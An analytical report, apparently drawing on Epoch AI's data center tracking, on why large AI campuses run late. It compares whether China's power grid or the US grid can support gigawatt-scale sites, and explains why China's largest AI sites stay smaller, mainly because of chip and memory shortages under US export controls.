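The other two misses are partly due to how the sites were measured. Epoch AI had called Fairwater Atlanta a "borderline" case, and its current timeline lists no further growth. Two more shells are going up there, but Epoch AI doesn't know whether Microsoft will be the tenant. According to its *Changelog*, Epoch AI removed five data centers and a tent from Prometheus's total in April 2026, after an industry expert said they were not used for the AI cluster. Part of that site's missing power is therefore due to the change in which buildings were counted.

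In the same log, Epoch AI moved its date for Abilene's last two buildings from July to November. Oracle had insisted in March that the site was on schedule, with all eight buildings due by the middle of the year.

Owners' claims can be much less accurate. In January 2026, Musk claimed that Colossus 2 had reached 1 GW. Satellite images suggested that it had only 350 MW of cooling capacity, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*. Epoch AI gives June as the date for reaching 1 GW.

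Across the industry, most announced capacity arrives late or never. SynMax's *Data Center Construction Trends 2025-2027* counted nearly 600 projects, totaling more than 30 GW, that were supposed to open in 2026. SynMax now expects about 200 of them, totaling around 10 GW, to open that year. SynMax sells construction data, so it has an interest in showing that announcements are unreliable, but Epoch AI's record also suggests that they are, even for sites where construction was visible.

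### Workers

Crews worked around the clock at Abilene. If the July 2025 workforce of about 3,000 was the average over the 29 months, building the campus took about 7,250 worker-years, or roughly 6,200 per gigawatt of facility power.

The same region now has to supply workers for Microsoft's adjacent 900 MW project and for the 2 GW Stargate campus in neighboring Shackelford County. At Abilene's rate, those two projects need about 18,000 worker-years. Spread over two and a half years, that is more than 7,000 people at a time, in and around a city of about 130,000. Most would have to come from elsewhere and would need housing.

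Electricians are probably the hardest workers to find. They do most of their work after the shell is complete, when any delay postpones the opening. An apprenticeship takes four or five years, so training can't relieve a shortage during one project. A developer can instead hire from other regions at higher pay, or have factories assemble electrical rooms and ship them to the site in large pieces.

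### Local bans and opposition

A town can stop a campus before construction by refusing to rezone the land. It can also ban data centers or adopt a moratorium, which temporarily halts new projects while officials write rules. In Wilmington, Ohio, the planning commission postponed a decision on a proposal by Amazon because of "unanswered questions", according to GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026).

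Lordstown, also in Ohio, has banned future data centers. The Stargate project there is mainly a server factory, and Epoch AI expected it to include a data center of no more than 0.3 GW. The ban therefore affects little of Stargate's planned 9 GW, though it could prevent a larger campus there later.

Opposition had not stopped any of the seven American Stargate sites by April 2026. In Saline Township, Michigan, foundation work on a 1.4 GW campus was under way despite local protests. Lawsuits have so far been similarly ineffective at the largest sites. The NAACP's case, for example, has not stopped the Southaven turbines.

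These cases probably understate the effect of local opposition, because Epoch AI's database omits projects that towns reject before construction. SynMax's figures include projects that failed to start, but they don't separate those stopped by local opposition from those that lacked money, power or customers.

Opponents may have more influence over a campus's energy supply than over its buildings. New Mexico has blocked a gas pipeline, which threatens a 2.2 GW Stargate site where foundations are already under construction. A developer has much more to lose at that stage than after a failed zoning vote, when it can still look for another town.

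### Chips change faster than buildings

Nvidia now releases a new generation of AI chips or a major upgrade about once a year. Rubin was due in the second half of 2026, and an "Ultra" version should follow in 2027 and a generation called Feynman in 2028. If a campus takes two years to build, Nvidia will therefore release at least one new generation before it is complete.

At Abilene, for example, the first two buildings have B200 chips and the other six have the newer B300, which has more memory but about the same peak speed in 8-bit calculations. Oracle planned to deliver its first systems with the next generation of chips, Rubin, to customers between September and November 2026, just as the last Abilene buildings were due to open with B300s.

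If compute per watt improves by 40% a year, a building that opens 13 months after the first could hold about 44% more compute on the same power. Owners can get some of this gain by waiting to choose the chips for later buildings. Amazon will probably do so at New Carlisle. The existing buildings there provide about 790 H100-equivalents per megawatt, and Epoch AI projects about 1,045 for those due in 2028, which should have Trainium3 chips.

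The choice of chips can change a campus's compute more than a construction delay does. The developer QTS is building a campus in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, probably for Meta. In October 2026, Epoch AI replaced some of the Rubin chips in its forecast for the campus with B300s, which cut the projected compute by 39%, from 3.7 to 2.3 million H100-equivalents (*AI data centers updates*).

Mixing chip generations also makes a campus harder to use for one training run. If every chip gets an equal share of the work, the faster chips have to wait for the slower ones at each step. Engineers can give the newer chips more work, or use the older ones for separate jobs such as answering users' questions.

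Older chips can still earn plenty of money. Oracle said that when contracts for its GPUs came up for renewal in the summer of 2026, it renewed or resold the capacity at prices 20% higher, even though most of those GPUs were at least four years old. While demand exceeds supply, an owner has little reason to leave a finished hall empty until better chips arrive. The decision is harder at a site with no spare power, because every old chip uses electricity that could produce more compute in a newer one.

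## Can China's grid supply larger campuses than the American grid?

China's power system could probably supply larger campuses than the American system could, and in more places. China adds generating capacity almost eight times as fast as the United States, and its planners steer data centers toward regions with more wind and solar power than the grid can use. But large substations take three to five years to build in China too, so a campus there may not get power any sooner than one in the United States.

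### The two systems in figures

| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity generated in 2025 | 10.6 trillion kWh | About 4.4 trillion kWh |
| Generating capacity | 4,160 GW (October 2026) | About 1,300 GW (end of 2025) |
| Capacity added in a year | About 410 GW (to October 2026) | About 53 GW (2025) |
| Peak demand | 1,557 GW (August 2026) | About 759 GW (July 2025) |
| Price for large users | 5.3 cents per kWh at one data center hub | About 8.5 cents per kWh, industrial average |

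China's capacity figures come from its National Energy Administration (NEA), as reported in 每日经济新闻's *国家能源局：截至10月底全国累计发电装机容量41.6亿千瓦，同比增长10.9%* (2026). The generation figures come from Yew and Wen's *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (2026), and the Chinese peak comes from Mysteel's *NDRC* (2026). The other American figures are rounded from federal statistics.

Capacity overstates China's lead, because much of what it builds is wind and solar. In the year to October 2026, China added about 186 GW of solar, 118 GW of wind and 104 GW of everything else, mainly coal, gas, hydroelectric and nuclear plants. Wind and solar supplied 22% of China's electricity in 2025, according to Xinhua's *China's newly installed wind, solar power capacity up 22 pct in 2025* (2026):

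average output = 0.22 × 10.6 trillion kWh ÷ 8,760 hours = 266 GW

The combined capacity of China's wind and solar plants averaged about 1,625 GW that year, so they produced about 16% of their maximum. At that rate, the 304 GW added in the latest year will produce about 50 GW on average. In the United States, about half of the capacity added in 2025 was solar and most of the rest was batteries, which only store electricity, so the new American wind and solar plants will produce less than 10 GW on average.

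Chinese demand is also growing quickly. The NEA expects consumption to rise by about 500 billion kWh in 2026, or 57 GW on average, according to *夏日经济| 7月以来全国用电负荷两度刷新历史纪录，电力保供两手抓* (陆, 2026). It estimates that computing centers used 170 billion kWh in 2025, less than 2% of national consumption, and forecasts that they will use 800 billion in 2030, according to *China's Power-Hungry AI Data Centers Could Help Ease Grid Strain, Experts Say* (Yicai, 2026). That forecast implies an average increase of 126 billion kWh a year, about a quarter of the growth expected in all electricity use in 2026.

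A campus that runs day and night depends most on plants that can generate power after dark. In the latest year, China added about 104 GW of capacity other than wind and solar, while its peak demand rose by about 50 GW, so its safety margin is probably growing.

The price comparison is less reliable. The Chinese figure is for Zhongwei, a hub in the northwestern region of Ningxia, where a nearby solar farm and a planned wind farm bring the cost down to 0.36 yuan per kWh, 20% below the local average, according to Caixin (2026). Prices on the coast are higher. Wang Chaoyang, who runs Alibaba Cloud's data centers, says that building a 1 GW campus in a cheap region instead of on the coast can save about 5 billion yuan ($740 million) a year. That would be a saving of 0.57 yuan per kWh, more than the whole price at Zhongwei, so his figure is probably an extreme case.

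### How China plans and moves power

State Grid, a state-owned company, runs the network in most of China. China Southern Power Grid serves five southern provinces and regions, and a separate state company serves western Inner Mongolia, which includes the data center areas of Horinger and Ulanqab. All three build according to government plans.

China's power plan for 2026 to 2030, *新型电力系统建设“十五五”规划*, calls for total capacity to grow from 3,890 to 5,400 GW and west-to-east transmission capacity to grow from 340 GW to more than 420 GW. American utilities usually wait for a customer's request and a study before they build. Gao Xing, an analyst at China Securities quoted by Caixin, argues that decades of flat demand led the United States to invest too little.

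Building power plants and lines ahead of demand can be wasteful. The average Chinese plant ran for the equivalent of 2,406 hours at full output in the first ten months of 2026, 214 fewer than a year earlier. But a new campus benefits if someone else has already paid for the spare capacity.

Most of China's wind, sun and coal are in the north and west, far from the largest cities. Ultra-high-voltage lines connect the two, mostly using direct current at 800 kilovolts or more. Direct current avoids the stability limit on long alternating-current lines, though it needs expensive converter stations at both ends. One conductor is 800 kV above ground voltage and the other 800 kV below, so the difference between them is 1,600 kV. At 5,000 amperes, the line carries:

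1,600,000 V × 5,000 A = 8 GW

iChongqing's *China’s Monthly Power Use Matches Japan’s Annual Consumption* (2025) describes an 800 kV line of this kind from Hami, in the far western region of Xinjiang, to the city of Chongqing. China had 46 ultra-high-voltage links in operation by July 2026, according to 刘 (2026), in *今年迎峰度夏全国用电负荷三创历史新高*. On July 14, transfers between provinces and regions reached 278 GW, about 18% of national demand. During the August heat, Beijing drew on solar power from Qinghai at midday and wind power from Heilongjiang in the evening, as 央视新闻's *全国用电负荷创新高 电力保供积极应对* (2026) reported.

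### Steering data centers west

China launched its "Eastern Data, Western Computing" programme in February 2022. It designates eight computing hubs and ten data center clusters, many of them in western regions with cool weather and plentiful renewable energy. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) reports that these data centers must have a PUE below 1.2 in the west and 1.25 in the east. New data centers at the hubs must also get 80% of their electricity from renewable sources, up from 50% in 2021, according to *the AI+ energy action plan* (China Policy).

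In April 2026, four government bodies signed NDRC's *Action Plan for Promoting Two-Way Empowerment Between Artificial Intelligence and Energy* (2026), which calls for officials to plan computing and electricity together. China Policy reports that pilot projects will pair gigawatt-scale AI facilities with their own energy systems. 王 (2026) explains in *人工智能与能源加速“双向奔赴”* that the plan also encourages batteries that support grid stability and explores direct supply from nuclear plants.

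Data centers can also get a "green direct connection", a private line from a wind or solar plant. Since May 2026, several users have been able to share one, with priority for computing. Provinces have a reason to approve these projects because the official statistics on unused renewable power exclude any output the projects waste.

Wang Yongzhen of the Beijing Institute of Technology says electricity from direct connections costs more than subsidized grid power. Grid companies are also resisting wider use of these connections, according to To Vima. Yicai reports that most Chinese computing companies buy from the grid and that some have no energy specialists. In the United States, by contrast, a federal pledge described in DOE's *Powering America's AI Future* requires technology companies to build, bring or buy new power supplies for their data centers.

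### What a gigawatt campus at Ulanqab would need

The operator Zhongjin Data has a computing base in Ulanqab, a city in Inner Mongolia close enough to Beijing for fast network links. The base is designed to use 2.1 billion kWh a year, or 240 MW on average. A dedicated 300 MW wind, solar and storage station supplies about 40% of that. The station therefore produces 32% of its maximum possible output, twice the national average for wind and solar.

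A campus that drew 1 GW all year would use 8.76 billion kWh, of which 80%, or 7 billion kWh, must be renewable. Supplying that would take 2.5 GW of wind and solar capacity if it generated the equivalent of 2,800 hours at full output a year. That is less than 1% of the wind and solar capacity China added in the latest year. At the national average output, it would take about 4.9 GW.

A campus could meet the 80% rule over a year and still often run on coal. On a windy, sunny day the wind and solar plants could produce up to 2.5 GW, far more than the campus needs, but on a calm night they would produce almost nothing. Covering a two-day lull would take 48 GWh of storage, which would cost about $14 billion at $300 per kWh, the price assumed earlier for American batteries, and almost $5 billion at a third of that price. Two 600 MW coal units could carry the whole load, with a third as a spare,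 and the grid already has many such units. Zhongjin's base also relies on the public grid as its final backup.

A 220 kV line carrying 3,000 amperes delivers about 1.1 GW, so the N-1 rule would require at least two lines. Wang Zesen, a researcher at State Grid's subsidiary in northern Hebei, told Yicai that connecting to a substation of 220 kV or above takes at least three to five years. Caixin's *China's AI Boom Puts New Strains on the Grid, Experts Say* (2026) contrasts this with the roughly eight months it takes to build a data center.

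The local network may also be too small. In Datong, a coal city in neighboring Shanxi, computing used more than 6 billion kWh in 2025, or 26.2% of the grid's load. The total local load therefore averaged about 2.6 GW, and one new gigawatt campus would raise it by almost 40%. A campus this large would need to connect to the main high-voltage network.

Ulanqab's cold, dry climate suits dry coolers, which conserve the region's scarce water. With warm coolant, the coolers would also work through most summer afternoons.

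| Step | Hub in Inner Mongolia | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a site | Government steers projects to designated hubs | Developer chooses, often applying to several utilities |
| New generation | Mostly planned years ahead by the state | Utility adds plants, or the developer buys its own |
| Firm power | Mainly coal, through the grid | Mainly gas, from the grid or on site |
| Large grid connection | At least 3–5 years for a new one | 3–4 years at Hyperion, up to 7 in northern Virginia |
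| Approval | Government review and the grid company's agreement | Local zoning, air permits and often a state utility commission |

The fastest Chinese project would therefore be at a hub where the substation already exists. If a Chinese project has to wait for a substation, an American developer with gas turbines could finish first. Stargate Abilene, for example, used both turbines and the grid, and took 29 months to pass 1 GW of facility power.

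### Does China have power to spare?

The answer depends heavily on how one counts.

| Measure | Apparent surplus | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| All capacity minus peak demand | About 2,600 GW | Every solar panel and wind turbine runs at full output at the peak |
| The same, without wind and solar | About 560 GW | No breakdowns, fuel shortages or low reservoirs |
| Official supply adequacy in 2025 | Less than 150 GW | The ratio compares dependable supply with peak demand |
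| Wasted wind and solar output | 28–83 GW on average | Users can take the power whenever it appears |

The official figure is the most useful for a campus that needs firm power. The five-year plan puts supply adequacy below 1.1 in 2025 and sets a binding target above 1.1 for 2030. If this is the ratio of dependable supply to peak demand, China's dependable supply exceeded its peak demand of about 1,508 GW by less than 10%. That margin is not clearly larger than those of American grids, though the two countries measure margins differently. Operators also need part of any margin to cover breakdowns.

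The grid coped with record demand in the summer of 2026. 魏 (2026) reports in *全国用电负荷创15.18亿千瓦历史新高* that wind and solar supplied more than 600 GW, over 40% of the total, when demand reached a new high at midday on July 10. Sxcoal's *China's power supply stable as summer peak enters critical phase, NEA* reported that the authorities had not needed to ask customers to use less power. Officials worry more about hot days without wind and about evening peaks, when solar output disappears.

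Location matters more than the national total. The NEA expected the northwest to have a surplus in summer 2026, the north and northeast to be in balance, and parts of the east, center and south to be short at peak times without power from other regions. A campus in Ningxia or Gansu would therefore draw on a surplus, while one near Shanghai or Guangzhou would add to a shortage.

**Wasted wind and solar power**

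Grids curtail, or reject, wind and solar power when they can't use or transmit it. Officially, China curtailed about 9% of its wind and solar output in the first half of 2026. *China's clean-energy boom runs into the limits of its power grid* (Buckton, 2026) reports that two research groups, Global Energy Monitor and the Center for Research on Energy and Clean Air, put the share at just over 26%, or 360 billion kWh. That is an average of 83 GW, more than four times the average power used by all of China's data centers in 2025. The official rates imply about 28 GW.

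In *Are Data Centers the Solution to China's Renewables Excess Capacity?* (2026), Damien Ma of the Carnegie Endowment argues that Beijing wants data centers to absorb this surplus. Ma notes that the largest clusters are in the regions that waste the most wind and solar power. The policy may continue for years, since the five-year plan sets a target of using only about 90% of wind and solar output nationwide.

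Running a campus only on surplus power would make little financial sense. At Zhongwei's price, electricity for 1 GW costs about $470 million a year, while servers and network equipment cost about $5.2 billion a year at Epoch AI's American prices. Leaving the chips idle half the time would waste $2.6 billion a year to save, at most, $470 million. An executive at a state power company, quoted by To Vima, said operators want to use expensive GPUs as intensively as possible and can't adjust their demand much.

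Some Chinese computing centers can adjust their power demand for short periods. During an evening peak in August 2026, 11 centers in northern Hebei cut their combined demand by more than 100 MW within about ten minutes, according to Yicai. Zhongjin says it can shift more than 30% of its load at Ulanqab, for instance by training models at midday. Such shifts make renewable power easier to use, but the campus still needs firm power for the rest of its load.

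**Half-empty data centers**

Some data centers in western China have more space and power than their customers use. Hanso cites a Beijing industry association's finding that data centers in the Gui'an, Qingyang and Zhongwei clusters used only 34–41% of their racks. Some local governments had built data centers to get subsidies without knowing who would use the computers. Yue Hao, a grid planner in northern Hebei, says northwestern data centers reach only 30% of their planned load by their fifth year.

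These figures show weak demand for many existing buildings, which may not suit modern AI chips, but they don't show that a new AI campus would stand empty. Underused data centers may even help a new campus, because they can leave substations with spare capacity.

Distance from users is a smaller obstacle than the price of a network line suggests. Hanso reports that a line carrying 1 gigabit per second costs about 160,000 yuan a month and can make up 75% of the cost of some computing tasks. In constant use, the line would move about 324,000 gigabytes a month, at roughly 0.5 yuan each. The monthly fee is high for a small customer who rarely uses the line, but trivial for a company training a large model. Services that need an instant response will still tend to stay near cities.

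**Who says China has an advantage**

Wang Jian, the founder of Alibaba Cloud, has said that electricity limits AI in the United States but not in China. Zhang Ping'an, the head of Huawei Cloud, argues that China should use its strengths in energy and networks to make up for less advanced chips (both spoke at a Shanghai conference described in Geopolitechs' *CEO of Huawei Cloud*). OpenAI has warned of an "electron gap" that threatens the American lead. All three have commercial interests in the debate. Huawei sells chips and power equipment, for example, and OpenAI wants the US government to speed up power plant construction.

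People who work on the grid are more cautious. Wang Zesen says the main problem is delivering enough power to a particular place at a particular moment, not the total supply. David Fishman of the consultancy Lantau Group doubts that renewable supply can keep up. In Yicai's *China's AI Computing Boom Tests the Limits of Green Power, Experts Say*, he predicts gaps between the green power data centers claim and what the grid delivers. Neither criticism rules out very large campuses, provided planners choose the sites well and accept coal as backup.

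### How large could the electricity supply allow a site to be?

A 5 GW campus at a windy hub would need about 12.5 GW of wind and solar to meet the 80% rule, or 4% of what China added in the latest year. Nine 600 MW coal units, plus a few spares, could carry the full load when the wind dropped. Some Chinese cities already have far more thermal capacity than that. Huainan, a coal city in the eastern province of Anhui, has 19.6 GW of thermal plants running or under construction, according to CCTV's *Huainan Is Securing an Emerging Field* (2026).

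If a region can gather 8 GW to send through one long-distance line, it could in principle supply an even larger campus of 8 GW near the sending end. The campus would compete with the distant cities that now rely on that power unless the state built more plants. In the United States, Meta's Hyperion could reach 5 GW in the early 2030s, but seven of the ten gas plants for it still await approval.

Timing is a tighter limit, because a Chinese developer who asked for a new high-voltage substation today would probably not get a campus's full supply until between 2029 and 2031. Larger sites before then would have to use connections that already exist or are under construction. Electricity alone is little reason for China's largest campuses to be smaller than America's.

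## Why are China's largest AI sites smaller than America's?

The largest Chinese AI site that outsiders have measured has less than a fifth of Colossus 2's power and about a twelfth of its compute. The main reason is a shortage of advanced chips. China could supply the electricity for much larger campuses, but US export controls keep out the best foreign chips and make it harder for Chinese companies to manufacture their own.

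### The largest known sites

| Site | Owner of the chips | Main chips | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents | Projected IT power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VNET Bayin, Ulanqab | Possibly ByteDance | Huawei Ascend 910C | 221 | 123,000 | 700 MW, late 2027 |
| Huawei Horinger | Huawei | Huawei Ascend 910B and 910C | 170 | 81,000 | 351 MW, early 2028 |
| Alibaba Zhangbei | Alibaba | Nvidia H20 | 169 | 32,000 | No further growth listed |

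VNET, a data center operator, says its Ulanqab campus is for training large language models. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) lists ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, as the user but calls this speculative. Four buildings were running by December 2025, and five more should be running by late 2027. VNET plans three gigawatt-scale clusters by 2036.

Huawei, China's biggest AI chip developer, owns the Horinger campus near Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) puts the capacity of the campus's AI halls at up to 286 MW. But companies reportedly use only about 76% of the racks in the district. Applying that share to the AI halls gives 217 MW, almost exactly what Epoch AI projects for December 2026, when a fourth building should open.

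Zhangbei, northwest of Beijing, has as much power as Horinger but only 40% of the compute. Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* (2026) attributes this compute to H20s, chips that Nvidia weakened to comply with US export rules. The H20 calculates slowly but moves data in and out of memory quickly. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the H20 may be better than an H100 at answering users' questions, so H100-equivalents understate what Zhangbei can do.

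### Could a larger site be missing from the list?

The energy company Envision says it has a gigawatt-scale AI campus in China. Its Galaxy Campus in Ulanqab opened on August 6, 2026, with a planned capacity of 2 GW and room for a million GPUs, according to *Envision, DeepSeek's Ulanqab pivot taps China's energy strengths, natl plan* (2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times. A million chips would be two thirds of what Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, so most of the campus is almost certainly still empty.

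Ulanqab's data centers also used too little electricity for any single site there to have been close to a gigawatt before July 2026. They used 4 billion kWh in the first half of the year, according to Caixin Global's *How a Windswept City in North China Became an AI Powerhouse* (2026). That is an average of about 920 MW for the whole city, which had attracted 84 data center projects by the end of 2025. Colossus 2 alone would average about 1,200 MW if it used 70% of its capacity.

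China might well have an unlisted AI site larger than VNET's. Epoch AI's database covered an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute in September 2026, and the three sites in the table hold 13% of the roughly 1.8 million H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk estimated were in China in the spring. But a site as large as Colossus 2 would have needed about 80% of the country's AI compute.

### How Horinger ends up with 7% of the compute

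Cottier and Bye estimate that Horinger has about 7% of the compute of Colossus 2. They used the figures for August 2026, when Colossus 2 had 946 MW. The gap has two parts:

- Power: 170 ÷ 946 = 0.18
- Compute per megawatt: 476 ÷ 1,175 = 0.41
- Compute: 0.18 × 0.41 = 0.07, or 7%

Colossus 2 has grown since then, so Horinger's share is now about 5.5%.

Power appears to matter more than the type of chip. Horinger would hold about 200,000 H100-equivalents if it had Colossus 2's chips, and 450,000 if it kept its own chips but had Colossus 2's power. But a hall draws little power until it has chips, so the chip shortage also helps explain why Horinger uses so little.

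The next table scales up the estimates for individual sites to show how much compute 1 GW of IT power would support with each type of chip.

| Chip | Site used for the estimate | H100-equivalents per MW | Compute at 1 GW of IT power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GB200 and GB300 | Colossus 2 | 1,175 | 1,175,000 |
| Nvidia H100 | Colossus 1 at its opening | 710 | 710,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | VNET Ulanqab | 557 | 557,000 |
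| Huawei Ascend 910B and 910C | Horinger today | 476 | 476,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | Horinger's next building | About 280 | 280,000 |
| Nvidia H20 | Zhangbei | 189 | 189,000 |

Huawei's newest chip, the 950DT, rates lower than the 910C in H100-equivalents. Each 910C combines two large pieces of silicon, and TSMC, the leading Taiwanese chipmaker, made many of these pieces. The 950DT has to rely on SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer. Larger pieces are more likely to contain a defect, so Huawei probably made the 950DT's pieces about 40% smaller to get more working chips. H100-equivalents don't count the 950DT's gains from 4-bit calculations, which many companies use to answer users' questions.

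A Chinese site with about 280 H100-equivalents per megawatt would need more than 5 GW of IT power to match Colossus 2's current 1.475 million H100-equivalents. China's grid might be able to supply that much power at a few hubs, but the site would also need about 2.9 million chips, almost twice as many as Huawei will make in 2026.

### Why Huawei can't make enough chips

The United States restricts what China can buy at two points in the supply chain. One restriction limits sales of the advanced lithography machines that print circuits on silicon. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC therefore packs about 113 million transistors into each square millimeter, half as many as the process its Taiwanese rival TSMC uses for Nvidia's next chips. SMIC also wastes more silicon. Blablová and Rahman (2025) reported in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* that fewer than half of SMIC's advanced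 chips worked, compared with 90% at TSMC.

The other restriction covers high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million stacks before controls took effect at the end of 2024, but that supply should run out in 2026. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, is only beginning to produce HBM in quantity.

Epoch AI's *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* (2026) estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026. Half will use slower memory instead of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), about 430,000 will use stockpiled and smuggled HBM, and only about 240,000 will use HBM made in China.

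| Year and assumption | Huawei's output (H100-equivalents) | Compared with Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| 2026, all sources of memory | 880,000 | Under 4% of 23 million |
| 2028, Chinese HBM only | About 1 million | About 1% of nearly 100 million |
| 2028, plus ten times as much smuggled HBM | About 11 million | About 11% |
| 2030, very fast growth in Chinese HBM | 12–18 million | 12–18% of Nvidia's 2028 output |

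If Huawei had only Chinese HBM, Nvidia's lead in 2026 would be much larger than in the first row. Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable HBM and gets 2.7 times as much compute from each gigabyte, so it would produce almost 200 times as much compute. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in memory to fall to 11 times by 2028 and its advantage in compute per gigabyte to rise to about 9 times, so Nvidia would still produce about 100 times as much compute. More memory therefore won't be enough to close the gap unless Huawei's processors also improve.

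Huawei hopes to get around SMIC's limits by stacking layers of circuits. Its first AI chip built this way is due in 2030, and it aims to match the density of a much more advanced manufacturing process in 2031. Nvidia should begin stacking denser layers in 2028.

These totals tightly limit the largest sites. In the scenario with only Chinese HBM, Huawei's entire 2028 output would fill less than a quarter of Fairwater Wisconsin, which should hold 4.5 million H100-equivalents that year. Other Chinese companies make AI chips, but ChinaTalk estimates that Huawei has made more than three quarters of the domestic compute so far.

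Epoch AI's projection for VNET's site may also be too optimistic. It assumes that the site will gain 265,000 H100-equivalents by September 2027, all from 910Cs. That would take about 345,000 chips, or 80% of the 910Cs that Huawei can make in 2026 before its foreign memory runs out. If VNET's customer had to fill the new buildings with 950DTs, the site would reach about 260,000 H100-equivalents instead of 388,000.

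### What China can still get from Nvidia

US rules on Nvidia's sales to China have changed repeatedly. The government restricted the A100 in October 2022, and a year later it restricted the modified versions Nvidia had designed for China. Nvidia then sold about 1.5 million H20s in China before the government began requiring a license in April 2025. Nvidia said in July 2025 that it would receive licenses to resume sales.

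Chinese companies also ordered the H200, which computes more than six times as fast as the H20. In the spring of 2026, ChinaTalk described those orders as unconfirmed and in "regulatory limbo". Nvidia's most capable chips remain illegal to sell in China, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*.

Smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents of banned chips into China by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The median estimate is 660,000, or about a third of China's compute. Smuggled chips are harder to gather at one site because a large cluster is easier to detect and, as ChinaTalk notes, Nvidia would not service it.

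Chinese companies can also rent Nvidia chips abroad, where export controls on the hardware don't stop them. ServerNews, citing the South China Morning Post, reported in October 2026 that this gives them access to about 1 million H100-equivalents, which could grow to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Some demand that might have justified a giant campus in Inner Mongolia therefore goes to places such as Malaysia.

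### DeepSeek's planned gigawatt

Bloomberg, citing unnamed sources, reports that DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI developers, plans a data center of about 1 GW at Ulanqab, with the first part opening in late 2027 or early 2028. The Next Web says DeepSeek has not confirmed the project, but the company has advertised for a senior data center engineer in the city.

DeepSeek wants at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs for the site and plans to use them to answer users' questions, not for training, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026). That is far too few to use a gigawatt. Epoch AI's projection for Horinger's next building allows an estimate of the power per chip:

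- The building has room for 100,000 chips. At 76% occupancy, it would hold 76,000.
- It would add 135 MW of IT power, or about 1.8 kW per chip, including servers and network equipment.
- 160,000 × 1.8 kW = 288 MW.

Even if the true figure were 1.4 times as high, the chips would need only about 400 MW and would provide about 81,000 H100-equivalents, the same as Horinger has today. Nvidia chips like those at Colossus 2 would need about 70 MW to provide that much compute.

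Filling a gigawatt of IT power would take about 560,000 of these chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make around 320,000 in 2026, and DeepSeek has reportedly ordered half of that. TechNode says the schedule depends on how many chips Huawei can produce. DeepSeek may use other hardware later, since it is reportedly designing its own chip.

### Do Chinese builders work faster?

Caixin Global reports that data centers take 6–12 months to build in China and 12–24 months in the United States, and that factory-made modules can cut the time to 100 days in Ulanqab. Nvidia's Jensen Huang has said that a data center takes three years to build in the United States, while China can build a hospital in a weekend. Satellite images of the largest AI sites show a much smaller difference in construction time.

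| Site | Land clearing | Months to first operation | IT power after 21 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | February 2025 | 8 | 1,246 MW |
| New Carlisle | February 2024 | 16 | 398 MW |
| VNET Ulanqab | March 2024 | 15 | 221 MW |
| Stargate Abilene | May 2024 | 16 | 206 MW |
| Alibaba Zhangbei | May 2024 | 17 | 169 MW |
| Huawei Horinger | October 2023 | 20 | 42 MW |

VNET built at almost the same pace as Crusoe at Abilene. Caixin Global's figures may leave out site preparation or apply to smaller buildings. The Chinese dates are also uncertain, because Epoch AI assumes that VNET needed three months to equip each finished building, rather than the five it usually assumes for U.S. sites.

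Chinese builders may be able to work faster than these sites suggest. One building at Horinger was almost structurally complete in February 2025 but didn't start running until May 2026. The images can't show whether its owner was waiting for chips, customers or the last cooling towers. If a lack of chips caused the delay, faster construction would only add more empty halls.

### How much money is going in?

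Epoch AI values Horinger at $6.4 billion and put Colossus 2 at $35.8 billion in August. These estimates can't show whether building is cheaper in China, because both work out at about $38 million per megawatt.

Huawei's AI chips are cheaper than Nvidia's, but the computing power they provide is more expensive. Epoch AI assumes a price of about $20,000 for Huawei's 950DT and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300. The B300 performs about five times as many 8-bit calculations per second, so computing power equivalent to one Nvidia H100 costs about $40,000 from Huawei and $16,000 from Nvidia. Enough Huawei chips to fill a one-gigawatt site would cost around $11 billion, less than the Nvidia chips would, but they would provide less than a quarter of the compute.

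China also invests less in computing than America does. Chinese planners cite an estimate that building the country's computing network will bring 4 trillion yuan of direct investment between 2026 and 2030, or about $120 billion a year. American spending on AI data centers and their equipment was 1.4% of GDP in early 2026, or more than $400 billion a year. Goldman Sachs projected that Chinese internet companies would invest $70 billion in data centers, according to Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*. Colossus 2 alone should cost $58 billion when it is finished.

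China also divides its money among many projects. In the eastern city of Wuhu, 15 companies have built data centers for a combined $37 billion, according to OODA Loop's *Stargate of China plan emerges to challenge US as AI superpower*. SpaceXAI had spent about that much on one campus by August. The 84 projects in Ulanqab average less than $900 million each.

### Could China build the largest sites if it had the chips?

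The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that if the United States allowed China to buy three million H200s in 2026, they would provide more compute than China could make for itself until at least 2028 or 2029. An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, so half of those chips would match Colossus 2. They would need about 2.1 GW of IT power, slightly less than Fairwater Wisconsin should have in 2028. China has sites planned at that scale, and Envision's may already have some of its buildings.

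**Software**

Weak software is a serious obstacle for Chinese chips, but it wouldn't affect a campus full of Nvidia H200s. Developers complain that Huawei's programming tools crash and lack clear documentation. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei chips but couldn't complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, so it went back to Nvidia.

Huawei tries to make up for slower chips by connecting more of them. Its newest system links up to 8,192 chips, while a standard Nvidia rack links 72. But messages between distant chips in Huawei's system have to share connections, which can become congested. Huawei has not published the measurements needed to judge how well the system works.

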